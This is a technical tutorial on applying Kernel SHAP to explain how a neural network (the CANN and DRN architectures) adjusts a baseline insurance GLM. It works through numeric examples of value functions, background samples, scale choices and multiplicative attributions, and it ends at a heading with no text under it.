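# Using Kernel SHAP to explain how a neural network adjusts a baseline model

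## Baseline models, neural adjustments and Shapley values

Kernel SHAP explains a model's prediction by assigning each input feature a positive or negative contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between that prediction and an average prediction. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It works with any predictive model because it needs only the model's outputs.

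Some predictive systems use a neural network to adjust the predictions of a simple statistical model that an institution already trusts. The simple model is the baseline model, and the two together form the adjusted model. Whoever has to approve such a system will want to know what the network changed and which features drove the change. Kernel SHAP can show this by explaining the adjusted model's prediction minus the baseline model's. The main published case is an insurance model, the Distributional Refinement Network (DRN), which Avanzi, Dong and colleagues proposed in *Distributional Refinement Network* (2024).

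### The model that institutions keep

In insurance the baseline model is usually a generalised linear model, or GLM. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, call GLMs near-ubiquitous among actuaries who sort risks into price classes. A GLM predicts the mean of an outcome, written μ, such as the number of claims on a policy in a year. It treats the outcome as random, with a distribution from a standard family that includes the normal, the Poisson and the gamma, and it ties the mean to the features x₁ to xₚ through one equation:

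g(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

The weighted sum on the right is the linear predictor, and g is the link function. The analyst picks g, and software estimates the β coefficients from past data. A prediction is calculated by applying the inverse function g⁻¹ to the sum. Pricing models mostly use the natural logarithm as the link, so the inverse is the exponential function, which turns the sum into a product.

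Suppose a motor insurer predicts yearly claims from whether the driver is under 25 and whether the driver lives in a city. The intercept β₀ is −2.526, the coefficient for youth is 0.405 and the coefficient for the city is 0.223. An older driver outside a city has a linear predictor of −2.526, so the model predicts exp(−2.526) = 0.08 claims a year. For a young driver in a city, the intercept and both coefficients sum to about −1.90, which gives 0.15 claims a year. Exponentiating the two coefficients gives factors of 1.5 and 1.25, and multiplying these by 0.08 also gives 0.15. Youth raises expected claims by half wherever the driver lives, and the model is simple enough to apply with a printed table.

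This GLM assumes that age has the same effect wherever the driver lives. If young drivers in cities have more accidents than the age and location factors imply, the model cannot represent this until somebody notices and adds a term for the combination by hand.

Institutions keep using generalized linear models (GLMs) despite their drawbacks for several reasons. Goldburd and colleagues note that multiplicative price structures are simple and practical to implement. Actuaries also learn about GLMs in their professional training, because the Casualty Actuarial Society has put the monograph that Goldburd, Khare and colleagues revised in 2025 on the syllabus for one of its exams. Luteijn, Tam and Fan (2026), in *Bridging transparency and predictive power*, attribute the continued use of GLMs to transparency, ease of interpretation and readiness for governance. A model is easier to validate, document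 and stress-test when one can plot its effects.

A Poisson GLM with a log link also has mathematical advantages. Wüthrich (2019), in *Yes, we CANN!*, points out that it has a single best fit and that its fitted predictions add up, over the whole portfolio, to the observed number of claims. Actuaries call this second feature the balance property. An ordinary neural network lacks it, and its prices also depend on the random numbers used to start training. This is awkward for an insurer that must collect enough premium in total and justify each individual price.

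### Adding a network term: the CANN

The combined actuarial neural network (CANN) keeps the GLM and adds one number to its linear predictor:

prediction = g⁻¹(linear predictor + network term)

The network passes the same features through its hidden layers to produce the extra term. A skip connection takes the GLM's part directly to the output, bypassing those layers. With a log link, adding a term multiplies the prediction by a factor. If the network term for the young city driver is 0.182, the factor is exp(0.182), or 1.2, and the prediction rises from 0.15 to 0.18. The network's factor can be different for every input, unlike the GLM's factor of 1.5, which is the same for every young driver.

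Wüthrich and Merz (2018), in *Yes, We CANN!*, set the network's output weights to zero at the start of training, so the CANN initially makes exactly the GLM's predictions. Training then lowers the deviance, the same measure of misfit that the GLM minimises, by picking up structure that the GLM lacks. If the deviance falls substantially, after allowing for overfitting, the GLM was missing something important, and they sensibly recommend replacing it with the CANN. Otherwise, they recommend keeping the GLM.

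Wüthrich tried this on 678,013 French motor policies. On data that the models had not seen, a constant prediction had a loss of 33.861 (in hundredths), the GLM 32.149 and the CANN 31.566. The network's improvement on the GLM was about a third of the GLM's improvement on the constant prediction. The network added 792 parameters to the GLM's 48, and nobody can interpret that many network weights by reading them in a table.

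CANNs differ in how much of the GLM they keep fixed. Wüthrich and Merz allow the β coefficients to be either frozen or trained further, and they also suggest a trainable weight between 0 and 1 on the GLM's part. Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2023), in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, call the version with output weights fixed at 1 the fixed CANN and the version with trainable output weights the flexible CANN. They also replace the GLM with a set of boosted decision trees. This is easy because, as *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) notes, a CANN requires only the baseline's predictions, not its structure. Freezing the coefficients and fixing the weights makes the adjustment easier to explain, because the network term is then the whole difference between the GLM and the CANN on the logarithmic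 scale. If training also changes the coefficients, part of the adjustment is in the linear predictor, and the network term alone will not show it.

A correction that improves a baseline model on one test can fail on another. Luteijn and colleagues studied a similar set-up on American life insurance records, with boosted trees instead of a neural network correcting a GLM's errors. On randomly chosen test rows, one such hybrid beat a separate, carefully prepared GLM, improving the deviance over a standard mortality table by 0.0516 against the GLM's 0.0466. On the later years 2018 and 2019, it did worse than that GLM, with an improvement of 0.0323 against 0.0373. The hybrid started from a cruder GLM, which may account for some of the drop. Another tree model, which started from the careful GLM's predictions, beat that GLM on both tests, so correcting a baseline can still work, but each correction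 needs to be checked separately.

### Reshaping the distribution: the DRN

A CANN adjusts the baseline's predicted mean, but an insurer may care as much about the chance of a very large claim, which can differ widely between two groups of drivers with the same mean. The DRN adjusts the baseline's whole predicted distribution.

It begins by cutting the range of outcomes into m intervals at the points c₀ < c₁ < … < cₘ. A GLM with, say, a gamma distribution gives a probability for each interval. For an input x and the interval from cₖ₋₁ to cₖ, that probability is

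bₖ(x) = F(cₖ | x) − F(cₖ₋₁ | x)

where F(c | x) is the baseline model's probability that the outcome is c or less. The network reads the features and produces one unrestricted number, lₖ(x), for each interval. From these come the adjustment factors:

aₖ(x) = [F(cₘ | x) − F(c₀ | x)] · exp(lₖ(x)) / Σⱼ bⱼ(x) exp(lⱼ(x))

The adjusted probability of interval k is the product aₖ(x) · bₖ(x). Exponentiating lₖ keeps every factor positive. The sum in the denominator runs over all m intervals, and together with the square bracket it makes the adjusted probabilities add up to what the baseline model gave the whole range, so the network can only move probability between intervals. If all the lₖ are equal, every factor is 1 and the baseline's interval probabilities don't change. The baseline's distribution is also unchanged below c₀ and above cₘ. Inside each interval, the DRN spreads the probability evenly.

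Suppose the baseline gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to claims of $0 to $1,000, $1,000 to $5,000 and $5,000 to $20,000, with no claims above that. If the network's exponentiated outputs are 1, 1 and 2, their average weighted by the baseline probabilities is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2. Dividing each output by 1.2 gives adjustment factors of 0.83, 0.83 and 1.67, so the new probabilities are about 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33. If claims are spread evenly within each interval, the mean claim rises from $3,650 to $5,125. Doubling one exponentiated output changes all three probabilities, which is one reason the network's raw outputs are a poor guide to how it adjusted the baseline.

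Real applications use far more intervals. In the 2026 journal version of *Distributional refinement network*, Avanzi, Dong and colleagues suggest starting with about one cutpoint for every ten training observations and merging intervals that hold too few. That much freedom invites overfitting. The main training loss checks, at every cutpoint, the predicted probability of an outcome at or below that point against what happened. To this the designers add three penalties, each with a coefficient that the user sets:

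- A Kullback–Leibler penalty, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It averages the logarithm of the baseline density over the DRN density, weighting by the baseline density, so it costs most to remove probability from places where the baseline put a lot. As its coefficient grows without limit, the DRN turns back into the baseline.
- A roughness penalty, which squares the change in slope of the density from one cutpoint to the next and so discourages spikes. Set very high, it flattens out real features of the distribution.
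- An optional mean penalty: the squared difference between the DRN's mean and the baseline's, averaged over the training data.

The mean penalty is the average squared adjustment to the mean. An adjustment may therefore be small because the baseline was right or because the penalty coefficient was large, and the attributions cannot be used to tell which.

Avanzi and colleagues tested the DRN on simulated claims with two correlated features, using 50,000 test observations. The negative log-likelihood, which scores the whole predicted distribution and is better when lower, was 1.2912 for the GLM, 1.2902 for a CANN and 1.2631 for the DRN. The typical error of the predicted mean was almost the same for the GLM (1.0033) and the DRN (1.0036), so the network had improved the shape of the distribution. A mixture density network, a flexible model with no baseline, had a slightly better negative log-likelihood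 of 1.2530, so tying the DRN to a GLM made it slightly less accurate here.

### The Shapley value

In both architectures, the adjusted model's output is easy to compute, but the features affect it jointly, so there is no obvious way to say how much of a change is due to each one. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley answered a similar question in game theory: how the members of a group should share what they earn together when some contribute more than others.

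Let D be the set of p players. For every subset S of D, called a coalition, let v(S) be what that coalition achieves by itself. The Shapley value of player j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what j adds by joining S. The first bracket is a weight: if the players arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S are already there when j walks in. The Shapley value is thus a player's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

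With two players, we can compute the sum by hand. Suppose a painter working alone would earn $10,000 on a house, a carpenter alone would earn $20,000, and the two together would earn $50,000. If neither works, they earn nothing. The painter adds $10,000 if she arrives first and $50,000 − $20,000 = $30,000 if she arrives second. Both weights are one half, so her Shapley value is the average, $20,000. The carpenter adds $20,000 when first and $40,000 when second, which averages to $30,000. Together they earn $20,000 more than they would separately, and each gets half of that extra amount.

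Four axioms single out this formula, in the sense that no other rule for sharing satisfies them all:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to v(D) − v(∅), the whole gain over the empty coalition. Here 20,000 + 30,000 = 50,000.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- *Dummy player*: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
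- *Linearity*: if a new game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.

An adjustment is the adjusted model minus the baseline model. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's share of the adjustment must equal its share of the adjusted prediction minus its share of the baseline prediction, provided that both games treat missing features in the same way.

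The Shapley axioms determine how to divide the total among the players once the value function v is fixed, but they don't specify how to choose v, which is the hard part when explaining predictions.

### From players to features

A fitted model generally cannot run with an input missing, but researchers had found ways around this before 2017. Lundberg and Lee describe one, Shapley regression values, which retrains the model on every subset of the features and compares the results. Another, Shapley sampling values, trains the model once and replaces an absent feature by averaging over values from the training data. A third, Quantitative Input Influence, was developed independently and uses almost the same sampling scheme.

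Lundberg and Lee brought these together with other explanation methods, among them LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction. All of them, they observed, explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₚ

They then proved that Shapley values are the only choice of those numbers with three properties they wanted. The numbers must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature absent from the input must get zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are present, that feature's number must not fall (consistency). They named the method SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, and defined v(S) as the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known. When no features are known, this is the average prediction, φ₀, which they call the base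 value.

The motor insurer's GLM can serve again. Suppose its customers fall equally into four groups: older and rural, young and rural, older and urban, young and urban. Their predictions are 0.08, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.15 claims a year. For a young city driver, the expected predictions are these:

| Known features | Expected claims per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1125 |
| Age only | 0.135 |
| Location only | 0.125 |
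| Age and location | 0.15 |

Age adds 0.0225 when it comes first and 0.025 when it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.02375. Location adds 0.0125 or 0.015, which gives 0.01375. Together they make 0.0375, the difference between 0.1125 and 0.15. The order matters because the model multiplies the features' effects. On the logarithmic scale the GLM is a sum, so the order has no effect. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, an attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. For youth that is 0.405 × (1 − 0.5), or about 0.20. We therefore hardly need SHAP to explain the GLM, but we do need it to explain the network that adjusts it.

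Shapley values are harder to define and compute for real portfolios than for the small example. The four groups in the example were equal in size, so a driver's age carried no information about where the driver lived. In real portfolios it often does, and "the expected prediction when age is known" then has more than one reasonable meaning. The number of coalitions also grows quickly with the number of features. The French claims data on which Avanzi and colleagues tested the DRN have 18 features, which gives 262,144 coalitions for each prediction. Kernel SHAP reduces the computation by estimating all the attributions at once, with a weighted regression on a sample of coalitions.

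### One prediction or the whole model, and two kinds of baseline

The figures for the young city driver are a local explanation because they account for one prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across its whole range of inputs. In a GLM with a log link and no interaction terms, the two are almost the same, since the factor of 1.5 for youth applies to every young driver. But a network may raise the predictions for young drivers in one region and lower them in another, so a local explanation from the first region would be a bad guide to the second. SHAP produces local explanations, and many of them must be combined to give a global one.

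The word "baseline" can also cause confusion. Writers on explanation often use it for the reference point from which attributions start, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. In insurance, the baseline is a model. For the young city driver, the baseline model predicts 0.15, while the base value of that model's explanation is 0.1125, the average prediction over all customers. The difference is larger for an explanation of the adjustment. If the network raises this driver's prediction to 0.18, the adjustment is 0.03, and the base value is the average adjustment over the background sample, the set of data rows whose values replace unknown features. That average could be close to zero, or even negative, while this driver's adjustment is positive.

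## Defining the adjustment to be explained

Kernel SHAP can give quite different attributions for the same network's adjustment, depending on which property of the two models' predictions we compare, on what scale, and against which background sample. An analyst should settle these choices before computing any attributions.

### The value function of the adjustment

Let A(x) be the adjusted model's prediction for an input x, B(x) the baseline model's, and Δ(x) = A(x) − B(x) the adjustment. Let hᵢ(S) be a hybrid row that takes the features in coalition S from x and all the others from row i of a background sample with n rows. Averaging over the hybrid rows gives each model a value function:

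v(S; A) = (1/n) Σᵢ A(hᵢ(S))

v(S; B) = (1/n) Σᵢ B(hᵢ(S))

The value function of the adjustment is their difference, which Avanzi and colleagues also use for the DRN:

v(S; Δ) = v(S; A) − v(S; B) = (1/n) Σᵢ Δ(hᵢ(S))

This is the average adjustment when we know only the features in S. Its Shapley values follow from the linearity axiom, with weights of 1 and −1 for the two models' games. With w(S) for the Shapley weight of coalition S, and sums over all coalitions that leave out feature j:

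φⱼ(Δ) = Σ w(S) [v(S ∪ {j}; Δ) − v(S; Δ)]

= Σ w(S) [v(S ∪ {j}; A) − v(S; A)] − Σ w(S) [v(S ∪ {j}; B) − v(S; B)]

= φⱼ(A) − φⱼ(B)

Both models must use the same background rows and the same rule for unknown features. The result holds for exact attributions, but estimating them from sampled coalitions introduces error.

Suppose the motor insurer's network raises the prediction for young city drivers from 0.15 to 0.18 claims a year and leaves the other three groups alone. For a young city driver, the explanations are:

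| | Base value | Age | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted model | 0.1200 | 0.03500 | 0.02500 | 0.18 |
| Baseline model | 0.1125 | 0.02375 | 0.01375 | 0.15 |
| Adjustment | 0.0075 | 0.01125 | 0.01125 | 0.03 |

The bottom row is the first row minus the second. Explaining the adjustment directly gives the same figures. The average adjustment is 0.0075 over all customers, 0.015 if we know only that the driver is young or only that the driver lives in a city, and 0.03 if we know both. Age adds 0.0075 when we learn it first and 0.015 when we learn it second, for an average of 0.01125. Location adds the same amounts.

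Now suppose the analyst explains the baseline model against all customers but the adjusted model against young drivers only. The adjusted model's base value becomes 0.15. Age gets 0 because every background row is a young driver, and location gets 0.03. Subtracting the baseline model's figures leaves 0.0375 for the base value, −0.02375 for age and 0.01625 for location. These still add up to 0.03, so checking the total does not reveal the mistake. But the negative value for age wrongly suggests that the network lowered predictions for young drivers.

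When the baseline model is a set of boosted trees, an analyst can accidentally mix two value functions by subtracting a TreeSHAP explanation from a Kernel SHAP explanation. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) points out that TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for trees, usually relies on a conditional value function, whereas Kernel SHAP typically uses a marginal one. Explaining Δ directly avoids the problem.

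Both models also need the same list of inputs. If the GLM uses age bands and the network uses exact age, the function B should take exact age and convert it to bands. A feature that only the network uses is then a dummy player in the baseline, with zero attribution, so its attribution for the adjustment equals its attribution in the adjusted model.

Linearity also helps explain the signs of attributions. Avanzi and colleagues explained a DRN's 90% quantile, the amount that a claim has a one in ten chance of exceeding, for one simulated input. The second feature's attribution was −0.108 for the DRN's prediction and +0.019 for the adjustment. If both explanations used the same background sample, the feature's attribution for the GLM's prediction must have been −0.127. The feature lowers the quantile in both models, but by less in the DRN, so its attribution for the adjustment is positive.

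### The average adjustment, φ₀

The efficiency axiom gives the identity that the rest of the analysis relies on:

A(x) = B(x) + φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₚ

Here φ₀ = v(∅; Δ) is the average adjustment, the adjustment we would expect without knowing anything about this input. If a network added $50 to every prediction, φ₀ would be $50 and every attribution would be zero, because no feature would help predict the size of the adjustment.

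For the mean, the motor insurer's φ₀ of 0.0075 means that the adjusted model predicts 750 more claims a year than the GLM in a portfolio of 100,000 policies like those in the background sample. If the GLM has the balance property and the background sample is its training data, φ₀ is also the amount per policy by which the adjusted model's predicted total exceeds the observed total.

In Avanzi and colleagues' simulated example, φ₀ was about 0.001 for the mean and −0.079 for the 90% quantile. They take the first value to show that the two models' means are almost identical on average, and the second as a sign that the GLM estimates quantiles poorly. However, they trained this DRN with a mean penalty of 0.1, the largest value their tuning allowed, so the near-zero φ₀ for the mean is weaker evidence that the GLM had the mean right.

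A chart of feature attributions that leaves out φ₀ can hide most of the adjustment. At the simulated input, the two features' attributions for the quantile were −0.032 and +0.019, which sum to −0.013. The total adjustment, including φ₀, was −0.092. Most of the reduction therefore came from φ₀, the DRN's average adjustment across the data.

Both φ₀ and the attributions change with the background sample. If we compare the young city driver only with other young drivers, φ₀ doubles to 0.015, location gets the remaining 0.015 and age gets nothing. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found a similar effect in simulated credit data. Using the same model, they compared one applicant, who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, with two groups. The delinquency contributed most to the applicant's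 worse score when the comparison was with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit contributed most when it was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories.

An analyst should therefore choose a background sample that fits the question. A sample of all customers suits the question of how the network changed this person's price relative to its usual effect. If a young driver asks why the network treated them differently from other young drivers, the sample should contain only young drivers.

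### Choosing the output

Kernel SHAP explains one number at a time, but a DRN predicts a whole distribution. We can compute many numbers from that distribution, such as the mean, a quantile, the variance or the probability of a claim above $10,000, and each has its own adjustment. Which one to explain should depend on the decision the model supports. An insurer bases the pure premium, the part of the price that covers expected claims, on the mean. For capital or reinsurance, a high quantile, which actuaries call Value at Risk, may matter more. The φ₀ values of 0.001 and −0.079 show how an explanation of the mean alone could miss a change in the upper part of the distribution.

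We can also explain several outputs together. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) writes each feature's attribution as a list with one entry per output, and the entries for each output add up to that output minus its average. Applied to a DRN's interval probabilities, this shows how much each feature raised or lowered the probability of each interval. In the example with three claim intervals, the network changed the baseline's probabilities by about −0.083, −0.05 and +0.133. These changes add up to zero for every input because the DRN only moves probability between intervals. By linearity, each feature's attributions across the intervals also add up to zero. If a feature has an attribution of +0.04 in the top interval, its attributions in the other two must total −0.04.

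The mean is the sum of the interval probabilities weighted by the interval midpoints. If the intervals are narrow, a feature's attribution for the adjustment to the mean is therefore approximately the sum of its interval attributions, weighted by the same midpoints. This does not work for quantiles, so an analyst who wants to explain the 90% quantile has to compute its attributions separately.

None of these outputs shows whether the adjustment improved the prediction. When the outcome is known, one can explain the model's loss instead, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) does for a model that predicts mortality from health survey data. The attributions for the predictions looked similar on training and test data, but those for the loss were much higher on the test data and pointed to blood lead as one source of the extra error. For an adjustment, the corresponding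 output is the adjusted model's loss minus the baseline's. A negative attribution then means that the feature helped the network reduce the error.

### Link scale or response scale

On the link scale, the adjustment of a CANN with a frozen GLM is just the network term, N(x):

g(A(x)) − g(B(x)) = N(x)

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that a feature's attribution in a linear model does not depend on the values of the other features. If the GLM has no interaction terms, any difference between city and country in the effect of youth on the link scale must therefore come from the network.

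On the response scale, with a log link, the adjustment is

A(x) − B(x) = B(x) · [exp(N(x)) − 1]

The baseline prediction now multiplies the network term, so every feature in the GLM can affect the size of the adjustment, including features that the network term does not use.

Suppose the baseline model predicts an annual cost of 1000 · exp(0.2 · x₁) dollars and the network term is 0.1 · x₂. We explain the input (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the only background row. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this use of a single reference row as a limiting case of the marginal value function. There are four coalitions:

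| Known features | Baseline ($) | Adjusted ($) | Adjustment ($) | Adjustment on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000.00 | 1,000.00 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1,221.40 | 1,221.40 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1,000.00 | 1,105.17 | 105.17 | 0.1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1,221.40 | 1,349.86 | 128.46 | 0.1 |

On the log scale, x₁ never changes the adjustment, so its attribution is 0 and x₂ gets the whole 0.1. On the response scale, x₁ adds nothing when it comes first and $23.29 when it comes second, which averages to $11.64. x₂ adds $105.17 when it comes first and $128.46 when it comes second, which averages to $116.81. Before rounding, the two attributions sum to $128.46.

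The network term does not use x₁, but x₁ still gets $11.64. The network raises every prediction with x₂ = 1 by 10.5%, and 10.5% of $1,221 is more than 10.5% of $1,000. The extra $23.29 arises only when both features equal 1, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. If the background row were (1, 0) instead, x₁ would have the same value in every hybrid row and would get nothing, while x₂ would get the full $128.46.

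Both sets of attributions are correct, but they serve different purposes. A customer who wants to know where an extra $128 on the bill came from needs the response scale, and x₁ does make that amount larger. A model validator who wants to know what the network has learned needs the link scale, because the response-scale attribution of $11.64 to x₁ could wrongly suggest that the network had found a new effect of that variable. The link scale is also better for improving the GLM, since any term an actuary adds will enter on that scale.

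Besides adding small amounts of credit, changing the scale can change an attribution's sign and which feature is most important. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found this in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* by explaining the same model's score on the link scale, its probability and its final decision. They studied models with a yes-or-no outcome and two independent, normally distributed features. When both features are exactly at their averages, both get zero attribution for the score. But for a probit model, whose link is the inverse of the normal distribution function, with an intercept of 1, coefficients of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their formulas give attributions of about 0.135 and 0.048 for the probability. These are positive because knowing a feature narrows the range of possible scores, and where the curve from score to probability flattens out, a narrower range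 means a higher average probability.

Final decisions are the hardest of the three to explain reliably. Kumar and Chandran show that attributions for a decision jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. The same problem arises when an analyst asks which features made the network reverse a rejection. Attributions for the adjustment to the score are more stable.

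We also can't convert an explanation from one scale to another after computing it. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two equally likely predictions with log odds of 0 and 4. The average of the log odds is 2, but the log odds of the average probability are 1.05. An analyst who needs both scales has to compute the explanation separately on each.

### Multiplicative SHAP for pricing

Link-scale attributions suit insurers' multiplicative price structures. Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle (2020), in *X-SHAP*, adapt Kernel SHAP to divide a positive prediction into factors:

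f(x) = ψ₀ · ψ₁ · … · ψₚ

The method runs Kernel SHAP on the logarithm of the prediction and exponentiates the results, so ψⱼ = exp(φⱼ). This replaces the ordinary average over background rows with a geometric mean, because the average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean. For a log-link GLM with independent features, ψⱼ is exp(βⱼ · (xⱼ − the average of xⱼ)), which is the GLM's factor relative to the average customer. In *Multiplicative SHAP Values*, Wu (2025) recommends the method to actuaries because they can read the results as rate relativities, where 1.25 is a 25% loading and 0.90 is a 10% discount.

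For an adjustment, the factors divide up the ratio of the two predictions:

A(x) = B(x) · ψ₀ · ψ₁ · … · ψₚ

By linearity on the log scale, each ψⱼ is the feature's factor in the adjusted model divided by its factor in the baseline model. In the worked example, x₁ has a factor of 1 and x₂ a factor of 1.105. For the motor insurer's young city driver, ψ₀ is 1.047 and age and location each have a factor of 1.071. Multiplying the baseline prediction of 0.15 by all three gives 0.18.

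Two features of these factors can mislead somebody used to rating tables. First, ψ₀ is a geometric mean. Read as an average increase, the motor insurer's ψ₀ gives 4.7%, but the average prediction rises from 0.1125 to 0.12, or 6.7%. The insurer should take the effect on total premium from φ₀ on the response scale. Wu wants the base to represent the portfolio's average premium, and a geometric mean will generally be lower than that.

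The second is that each factor is specific to one policy. Bouneder and colleagues prove that their factors are the only ones that multiply to the prediction and preserve ratios, meaning that removing one feature changes a second feature's factor in the same proportion as removing the second changes the first's. If the model contains interactions, a feature's factor can still differ between policies, although Wu takes the result to mean that the relativity between young and old drivers should stay the same whatever vehicle they drive. In the motor insurer's adjustment, the factor for youth is 1.071 for a young driver in a city and 1.023 for one in the country. An actuary therefore cannot copy a factor from one explanation into a rating table and apply it to everybody.

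### Other ways to explain how two models differ

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) also subtracts one model's attributions from another's, but does so to audit updates to a classifier. It compares 45 pairs of model versions on three standard datasets. It measures each feature's attribution by occlusion, replacing the feature's value with a typical value from the training data and recording how far the model's score for a class falls. It uses the same replacement values and the same class for both versions, which corresponds to using a common background sample and output.

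Occlusion takes less computation than Shapley values, but its attributions need not add up to the change in the prediction. In the worked example on the response scale, replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the adjustment by $23.29, and replacing x₂ with 0 lowers it by $128.46. These amounts add up to about $152, more than the $128 adjustment, because occlusion counts the interaction twice. Hemmat and Fatemi track this gap as a warning sign. It was zero for five pairs, including minor changes of settings, but averaged about 30 points of score for random forests. An insurer that has to account for every dollar of an adjustment would do better with Shapley values.

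Other researchers train a new model to describe the differences. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) fits decision rules that predict where two models disagree. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) trains a model on cases where two classifiers disagree, using features that the user proposes, and interprets that model with SHAP. *VERBA* (2025) uses a large language model to describe the differences between two models in words, and tests each description by how well one model's predictions can be reconstructed from it.

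These approaches can be easier to understand than thousands of separate attributions. A rule such as "the models' predictions differ for young drivers in cities" would describe the motor insurer's whole adjustment. But a rule or a second model can miss some of the differences, and SHAP values computed for the second model explain its output rather than the actual adjustment. We can calculate the exact difference between the baseline and adjusted models' outputs for any input, so Kernel SHAP can explain the adjustment itself.

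## Computing the attributions with Kernel SHAP

Once the analyst has chosen an output, a scale and a background sample, the value function gives an average adjustment for every coalition. Kernel SHAP turns these averages into attributions by fitting one weighted regression for all the features together. If the regression includes every coalition, it gives the exact Shapley values. It can also estimate them from a sample of coalitions, and Lundberg and Lee found that this takes fewer model evaluations than estimating each feature's Shapley value separately to similar accuracy.

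### The algorithm

To explain the adjustment for an input x with p features:

1. Choose the coalitions: all of them if p is small, otherwise a sample.
2. For each coalition S, build the hybrid rows hᵢ(S) by copying the background sample and overwriting the columns of the known features with their values in x.
3. Run the adjusted model and the baseline model on the same hybrid rows.
4. Subtract the baseline prediction from the adjusted prediction in each row, and average the differences. The result is v(S; Δ).
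5. Fit the attributions to these averages by weighted least squares, under two constraints.

The manual of the R package *kernelshap* lists much the same steps for a single model. To explain an adjustment with such software, the analyst writes a function that runs both models on any given rows and returns the differences between their outputs, then passes that function to the software as if it were one model.

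The regression in step 5 chooses φ₁ to φₚ to minimise

Σ π(|S|) · [v(S; Δ) − φ₀ − Σ φⱼ]²

The outer sum runs over the coalitions, and the inner one over the features in S. A coalition of s features has the weight

π(s) = (p − 1) / [C(p, s) · s · (p − s)]

where C(p, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for a coalition of one feature, 0.125 for two and 0.25 for three. The weights are always symmetric like this, and they fall steeply towards the middle when there are many features. With 18 features, a coalition of one has about 13,000 times the weight of a coalition of nine.

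For the empty coalition and the full one, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the regression must fit those two exactly. These are the constraints:

φ₀ = v(∅; Δ)

φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₚ = Δ(x)

Both right-hand sides are easy to compute directly. Avanzi and colleagues use the same constrained regression for the DRN and fill in the unknown features with values from a subset of the training data.

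### A three-feature adjustment in full

Suppose a motor insurer's GLM has a base price of $400 a year, multiplied by 1.5 for young drivers, 1.25 for city drivers and 1.2 for powerful cars. The network multiplies the GLM's price by 1.2 for young city drivers and by 0.9 for powerful cars. A young city driver with a powerful car pays $900 under the GLM and $972 under the adjusted model, so the adjustment is $72.

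The background sample has two rows: an older driver in the country with an ordinary car, and an older driver in a city with a powerful car. If we know only that the driver is young, the hybrid rows are a young country driver with an ordinary car and a young city driver with a powerful one. The adjusted model charges them $600 and $972, an average of $786. The GLM charges $600 and $900, an average of $750. The average adjustment for this coalition is therefore $36. The other coalitions work the same way:

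| Known features | Adjusted model ($) | Baseline model ($) | Adjustment ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 470 | 500 | −30 |
| Age | 786 | 750 | 36 |
| Location | 520 | 550 | −30 |
| Car | 486 | 540 | −54 |
| Age, location | 936 | 825 | 111 |
| Age, car | 810 | 810 | 0 |
| Location, car | 540 | 600 | −60 |
| All three | 972 | 900 | 72 |

The top row gives φ₀ = −30, so the three attributions must add up to 72 + 30 = 102. With three features, the six remaining coalitions all have a weight of 1/3, so we can minimise the unweighted sum of squared errors.

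We write a for the attribution of age. The coalition with only age known is 66 above φ₀, which contributes the squared error (a − 66)². The coalition of location and car is 30 below φ₀. The attributions of location and car must add up to 102 − a, so this coalition contributes (−30 − (102 − a))², or (a − 132)². The other coalitions, paired in the same way, add no terms in a. Age adds 66 when we learn it first and 132 when we learn it last, and the sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between these values, at 99.

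For location the two figures are 0 and 72, with a midpoint of 36. For the car they are −24 and −39, with a midpoint of −31.5. The three midpoints add up to 103.5, which is 1.5 too much. Moving any of the three attributions away from its midpoint increases the error at the same rate, so the best solution takes 0.5 off each:

| φ₀ | Age | Location | Car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 98.50 | 35.50 | −32 | 72 |

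Shapley's formula gives the same answer. Age adds $66 when it comes first, $141 after location, $54 after the car and $132 when it comes last. With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, these average to $98.50.

The regression does not fit the individual coalitions well. For age alone, it predicts −30 + 98.50 = $68.50, but the true value is $36. The gap comes from interactions between features, which a sum of separate attributions cannot represent. The attributions are still exact Shapley values, so the poor fit does not mean there is a mistake in the calculation.

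### Why the regression returns Shapley values

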